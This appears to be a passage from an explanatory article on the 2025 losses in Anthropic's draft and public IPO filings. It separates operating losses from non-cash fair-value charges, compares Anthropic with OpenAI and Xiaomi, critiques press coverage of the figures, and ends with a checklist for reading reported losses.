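OpenAI had a similar charge in 2025. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Financial Times report from June 2026, explains that OpenAI's investors used to receive convertible interest rights instead of ordinary shares. These rights counted as liabilities, and their rising value produced a charge of roughly $30 billion. A Financial Times source did not expect the charge to recur, because OpenAI had restructured into a for-profit corporation in October 2025.

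Published figures for OpenAI's net loss differ by more than $21 billion. The Financial Times report put the loss at about $39 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors put it at $60.4 billion, based on audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

Both accounts put total costs at $34 billion, so they don't seem to differ on the business itself. With revenue of $13.07 billion, those costs give an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. The discrepancy must come from items below the operating loss or from different definitions of net loss.

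The $60.4 billion may be the loss for all of OpenAI's owners, and the $39 billion the part that belongs to one group of them. Companies with several classes of owners often report both a total loss and each group's share, so both figures could come from the same audited accounts.

Another possibility is that someone mistook the charges below the operating loss for the net loss, since subtracting the $20.92 billion operating loss from $60.4 billion leaves $39.48 billion. The match is close, but the Financial Times had a role in publishing both totals within a month, which makes such a basic mistake less likely. Neither account reconciles the two totals. The bottom rows of OpenAI's income statement, where a company divides its loss among its owners, should settle the matter.

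Fortunately, a comparison of the two businesses doesn't require either net loss:

| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.585 | 13.07 |
| Operating expenses, $ billion | 12.65 | about 34 |
| **Operating loss, $ billion** | **8.06** | **20.92** |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.76 | $2.60 |

OpenAI's operating loss and expenses were both about 2.6 times as large as Anthropic's, and its revenue was almost three times as large, so Anthropic lost slightly more relative to sales. Comparing net losses would give a different impression, because Anthropic's $42 billion is larger than one figure for OpenAI and much smaller than the other.

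The Financial Times report also gives an OpenAI loss of $8 billion, which is not comparable to Anthropic's $8.06 billion operating loss. OpenAI's figure excludes restructuring charges and other non-cash items, while Anthropic's includes its non-cash operating expenses. OpenAI's operating loss was nearly $13 billion larger than the $8 billion figure, so comparing the two figures directly would make its business look far less costly than it was.

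Even the ratios to revenue depend on accounting choices. When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud marketplace, the developer may record the full price as revenue and the marketplace's cut as an expense, or record only what it receives. The choice changes revenue and expenses by the same amount, so the operating loss stays the same in dollars but changes per dollar of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors raised this issue about Anthropic before the S-1 appeared. The difference between $1.76 and $1.60 is small enough that accounting choices could explain it.

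Anthropic and OpenAI also buy computing from their investors. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon both holds Anthropic's notes and supplies it with computing. An operating loss includes what a company pays such a supplier for computing, but not the supplier's gain as an investor.

### Xiaomi before and after its listing

The later accounts of Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, show what can happen to such a charge after a listing. Xiaomi listed in Hong Kong in July 2018, and its prospectus and annual reports give these results:

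| Billion yuan | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating profit | 12.2 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| Fair-value change on preferred shares | −54.1 | +12.5 | 0 |
| Net result | −43.9 | +13.5 | +10.1 |

At the end of 2017, Xiaomi recorded its preferred shares as a liability of about 161 billion yuan, and its total liabilities far exceeded its assets. The preferred holders were waiting for shares rather than cash, so the company was not in financial trouble.

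Xiaomi's charge became a gain in 2018. The company sold its shares at HK$17, the bottom of its price range. That price valued the preferred shares below Xiaomi's estimate at the end of 2017, and it recorded the decrease as income. The preferred shares then converted into ordinary shares, so the liability moved into equity and the fair-value item disappeared from later income statements.

Xiaomi's net result improved by 57 billion yuan in 2018, but its operating profit fell by 11 billion yuan. The fall was mainly due to a share award worth nearly 10 billion yuan to its founder, Lei Jun. That award was also non-cash, so the operating result needed some interpretation too. In 2019, with no preferred shares left to remeasure and no award of that size, the operating and net results were close again.

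Xiaomi's accounts support Mowshowitz's view that such charges can disappear without harming the business. All of Xiaomi's preferred shares converted at its listing, but most of Anthropic's notes did not, so Anthropic could report a similar gain after its own listing. If its shares ended 2026 at $60, well below the IPO price, it would record a gain of about $17 billion on the rollover notes, probably enough to give it a net profit for the quarter.

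## Checking how the press reported the loss

The press reported Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025 more than five weeks before it reported that a $34 billion convertible-financing charge accounted for most of the loss. After that, some reporters mentioned the charge, but others repeated only the loss.

### August: the net loss without the charge

The earliest report of the figure appears to be a Bloomberg News story of 20 August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the next day as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). The story was mainly about how much money Anthropic hoped to raise. In the sixth paragraph, Bloomberg put the 2025 net loss at almost $42 billion, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024, and attributed the figures to documents it had seen. The story did not mention the fair-value charge or the operating loss.

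*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), published by Bloomberg on 15 August, described what Anthropic was telling prospective investors. Bloomberg had seen some of the company's financial documents. The article reported preliminary revenue and a positive adjusted operating result for the second quarter, but it did not give a net loss for 2025. Its revenue figures of $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second agree with the later S-1, so the documents seem to have been accurate. It is unclear whether they showed the charge, and the article may have left out the loss because the documents did.

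Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, about $5.3 billion less than its net loss. A fair-value charge smaller than the one in 2025 most likely explains the difference, because by the end of 2024 Amazon's notes were already worth $8.5 billion more than Amazon had paid for them. Bloomberg's comparison shows the net loss growing about fivefold, but that probably reflects the rising value of the notes more than the state of the business, since the operating loss grew only 2.7-fold.

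Other sites repeated the net loss within hours. *Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX's record IPO raise when it finally floats* (Wheatley, 2026) credited Bloomberg for the IPO plans and described "a lot of ambiguity" in Anthropic's finances. It contrasted a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 with the $42 billion net loss for 2025. Much of the apparent ambiguity comes from comparing one quarter's operating result with a full year's net result.

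The technology site The Next Web put the loss in a subheading of *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* (2026). The article gave the net loss three times without mentioning the charge or naming a source for the figure, so readers could not tell that it came from documents that only Bloomberg had reported seeing.

*Anthropic IPO规模有望超越SpaceX纪录 估值逼近万亿* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, attributed the net loss to the huge computing resources needed to train advanced AI models. But all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the net loss. The mistake is easy to understand, because Bloomberg's story discussed the high cost of building AI systems two paragraphs after giving the net loss, though it did not say that one caused the other.

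### What Reuters reported on 28 September

Echo Wang's report for Reuters supplied the two missing figures, the operating loss and the charge. Wang had reviewed the draft prospectus, whereas Bloomberg had described its source only as "documents". Reuters said the revenue growth and operating loss were "reported here for the first time", a claim that could not have covered the net loss.

Reuters gave the $42 billion net loss in the second paragraph of its story and the operating loss, as "more than $8 billion", in the third. The $34 billion charge came in the twelfth, after passages on Anthropic's valuation, AI safety and the timing of the IPO. Someone who stopped after three paragraphs would have seen two very different losses and only a vague explanation of the difference.

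The opening also suggested the wrong cause for the loss. Wang described Anthropic's bet on AI, wrote that "the cost to get there will be staggering", and gave the $42 billion net loss in the next sentence, which made the loss look like money spent on developing AI. The twelfth paragraph corrected that impression by explaining that the charge was not "money the company spent running its business".

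Reuters correctly describes the charge in its twelfth paragraph as an increase in the estimated value of financing that could turn into shares. Its third paragraph, which says the operating loss excludes the charge, wrongly calls it "writedowns of various liabilities mostly tied to previous fundraising". Writing down a liability means reducing it, but Anthropic had to write its liabilities up. A reader who knows the word "writedown" from news about failed investments might conclude that something Anthropic owned had lost value.

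Reuters also didn't make clear whose explanation this was. It cited the prospectus for the net loss and "the documents" for the operating loss, but named no source in the paragraph about the charge. The amount presumably came from the prospectus too, but the statement that Anthropic had not spent the money could be the company's wording or the reporter's reading of the accounts. Anthropic declined to comment.

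Still, this was the most useful press report on the 2025 loss until then. It contained everything a reader needed to reconcile the two losses, and its figures were consistent with each other. Its main weakness was the order in which it presented the figures.

### How six follow-up reports treated the charge

The follow-up reports of 29 and 30 September drew on Reuters, though not all of them made that clear. Besides those by Dina at The Next Web and Gruber at Daring Fireball, they include *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), written for InvestmentNews's readership of financial advisers. *Fortune* published *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026), and the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, published *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala).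 The Korea Times reprinted the Reuters text under a summary and a list of key facts.

| Report | Loss in the headline | Where the charge appears | Where the operating loss appears | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina, The Next Web | $42 billion | Subheading and third paragraph | Fourth paragraph | Credits Reuters and states that the site has not seen the prospectus |
| Almazora, InvestmentNews | None | Fourth paragraph | Summary line and first paragraph | Credits Reuters |
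| Nolan, *Fortune* | "Steep losses", no figure | Nowhere | Second paragraph | Credits Reuters |
| Kanchwala, Free Press Journal | $42 billion | Second paragraph | Summary and second paragraph | Cites the prospectus, but follows the Reuters text closely |
| Gruber, Daring Fireball | None | Only as unexplained "writedowns" in a quotation | In a quotation | Quotes Reuters |
| Reuters text in The Korea Times | None | Key facts and twelfth paragraph | Third paragraph | Reuters saw the draft |

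The headlines didn't reliably show how well the articles explained the charge. Dina and Kanchwala put $42 billion in their headlines but explained the charge sooner than Reuters did. Nolan left the figure out of the headline but never mentioned the charge.

Almazora led with the operating loss, which was the most helpful choice for an investor. The summary line gives "more than $8 billion in 2025 losses on an operating basis", and the net loss first appears beside the charge that explains most of it. But Almazora, like Kanchwala, repeated the Reuters phrase about writedowns.

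Unlike The Next Web's August article, Dina's article for the same site named its source, acknowledged that the site had not seen the document, and gave the charge its own section. Reuters had published the explanation between the two articles.

Gruber's post left out Reuters' explanation of the $34 billion charge. It quoted the paragraphs containing the net loss and the operating loss, then put an ellipsis and resumed with the paragraph on Anthropic's two largest customers, just after the one that explains the charge. The cut removed nine paragraphs, most of them about other subjects, so Gruber may not have been trying to hide anything. But anyone who read only the post saw a $42 billion loss with no sign that most of it was non-cash.

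Gruber's own argument does not depend on the missing paragraph, because he compares about $13 billion of spending with about $5 billion of revenue, and both are operating figures. Only Gary Marcus's joke, which ends the post, relies on the net loss.

All six reports of the charge rely on Reuters's reading of one draft, so they count as one source. Almazora credited "Reuters and other outlets", but outlets that repeat Reuters add no evidence. Bloomberg's August story separately supported the net loss. For the charge and the operating loss, readers had to trust Reuters until the S-1 became public in October.

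### Incomplete headlines and actual errors

A headline that gives a $42 billion loss for 2025 is accurate, because net loss is a standard accounting figure. It is incomplete, because many readers will take "lost" to mean "spent and did not earn back". Headlines rarely have room to explain convertible notes, but the article below can. An error is different from an omission because readers would have to disbelieve it to understand the loss correctly.

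Nolan's opening treats the net loss as cash spent, describing Anthropic as "burning cash—losing $42 billion last year". Anthropic did use up cash in 2025, but far less than that. The article later gives the operating loss without explaining why it is so much smaller, so a careful reader could notice the gap but not learn the reason for it.

Kanchwala reported the charge correctly but wrote that the prospectus "is out" when it was still confidential. The error matters because readers may trust a public document more than a leaked one, and may assume that the reporter has read it.

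A third error began at Reuters, where a missing "s" made spending planned over several years look like one year's spending. In the early version carried by the radio station 93.3 The Drive, Reuters wrote that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing "in coming year". The version Gruber quoted on 30 September has "in coming years". By then Kanchwala had repeated the one-year period, and the summary in The Korea Times had changed it to "next year".

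Neither the draft nor the arithmetic supports the one-year reading. Almazora lists what Anthropic expected to spend with each of six partners, using a second Reuters report:

| Partner | $ billion | Period or terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom-related leases | 161.2 | Neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
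| xAI | up to 84.5 | Through 2029, mostly cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Advanced Micro Devices | over 20 | – |
| **Total** | **about 518** | |

The amounts add up to the $518 billion in the reports, so this is a total for about a decade. A company with $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 could hardly have planned to spend more than 100 times as much in one year. The table also shows that Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI spending at short notice, so it is not quite accurate to call the whole sum "committed". The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts make up 80 percent of the total, which matches the share that Reuters described as payable regardless of how much Anthropic used.

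Some figures in the reports differ only in wording or precision. Nolan wrote that revenue rose by 1,088 percent, and Reuters wrote that it grew 12-fold. These agree, because an increase of 1,088 percent makes revenue almost 12 times as large. Dina and Nolan gave the operating loss as $8.06 billion, while the early Reuters text had "more than $8 billion". Both credited Reuters, which suggests that they took the more exact figure from a later version or a related story.

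### October: a bigger loss and an earlier explanation

The same pattern recurred on 20 October, when The Wall Street Journal reported on a newer draft showing a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from revaluing the notes, but *Anthropic posts staggering $80.7 billion net loss in first half of 2026* (Levi, 2026), which credited the Journal, presented the loss as exposing "the enormous financial costs" behind the company's growth.

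Reuters soon had the draft as well. The Utah news site KSL ran the Reuters story as *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026), but the page's web address still ends in "wsj-reports". Web addresses often keep the wording of an earlier headline, so Reuters probably began by summarizing the Journal's report, then rewrote the story after reviewing the draft itself.

Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) mentioned the rising value of the notes in its first sentence. Reuters' September report had not mentioned this until the twelfth paragraph.

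Other outlets still linked the loss to computing. Quasim (2026), in *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion loss in first half of 2026*, continued the headline with "as AI infrastructure costs surge". Anthropic did make that loss, and its infrastructure costs did rise steeply, but headline writers often use "as" to suggest a cause, and here it suggests the wrong one. Compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $9 billion in the half-year, according to Radar Digital's *US$ 80.7 billion loss includes US$ 72 billion adjustment* (2026).

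Radar Digital's headline shows that the explanation can fit in a headline. It names the loss and the accounting adjustment in about ten words, without calling the loss staggering or imaginary. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reports Massive $80.7 Billion Net Loss In First Half Of 2026* (2026) omits the charge from its long headline, but its short description attributes most of the loss to accounting charges.

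When the public S-1 appeared on 26 October, reporters could use the filing instead of relying on a leak. *Fortune*'s headline gave the $80.7 billion net loss beside $16.3 billion of revenue. Nolan explained the fair-value charge in the seventh paragraph, gave the operating loss in the eighth, and linked to the filing. This was a clear improvement on Nolan's September article, which had left out the charge and treated the net loss as cash.

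The headlines had not improved. *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (Katz, 2026) led with the loss, and the article's description mentioned soaring infrastructure costs but not the charge. InvestmentNews, which had kept the loss out of its September headline, now included it in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026). The eight October headlines from Reuters, Tech Startups, The American Bazaar, Radar Digital, the Free Press Journal, *Fortune*, TheWrap and InvestmentNews all gave the net loss, but only Radar Digital's mentioned the adjustment.

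In June, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that OpenAI's net loss for 2025 had reached "a staggering $39 billion" as the company "continued to spend heavily" on AI models. The summary above the article gave the much smaller loss without non-cash items, but a reader who skipped it would have been left with the same mistaken explanation that CFi.CN later gave for Anthropic's loss.

### Checking a reported loss

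Four checks would have caught nearly all of these problems, and most take less than a minute.

1. Find the period. Make sure that the loss covers the same length of time as any revenue, profit or earlier loss beside it. For future spending, look for an end date. If a sum seems impossible for one year, it may cover ten.

2. Find out whether the loss is operating or net. If the report gives only one, look for total operating expenses. An operating loss can't be larger than those expenses, even if the company sells nothing. Anthropic's were $12.65 billion in 2025, so at least $29 billion of its $42 billion net loss had to come from somewhere else. For the first half of 2026, they were about $17 billion against a net loss of $80.7 billion.

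3. Separate cash from non-cash items. Phrases such as "accounting charge", "fair value" and "remeasurement" usually indicate a non-cash item. The cash flow statement shows how much cash the company actually used. Be wary of "burning cash" beside a net loss, and of "as" or "due to" before a cause that the article doesn't support with figures.

4. Trace who saw the document. Follow the links and credits back to a reporter who writes of having seen or reviewed it, and count those reporters rather than the articles that repeat them. Check whether the original story has changed since others copied it. Once the company has filed publicly, skip the chain and open the income statement. For Anthropic, that has been possible since 26 October 2026.
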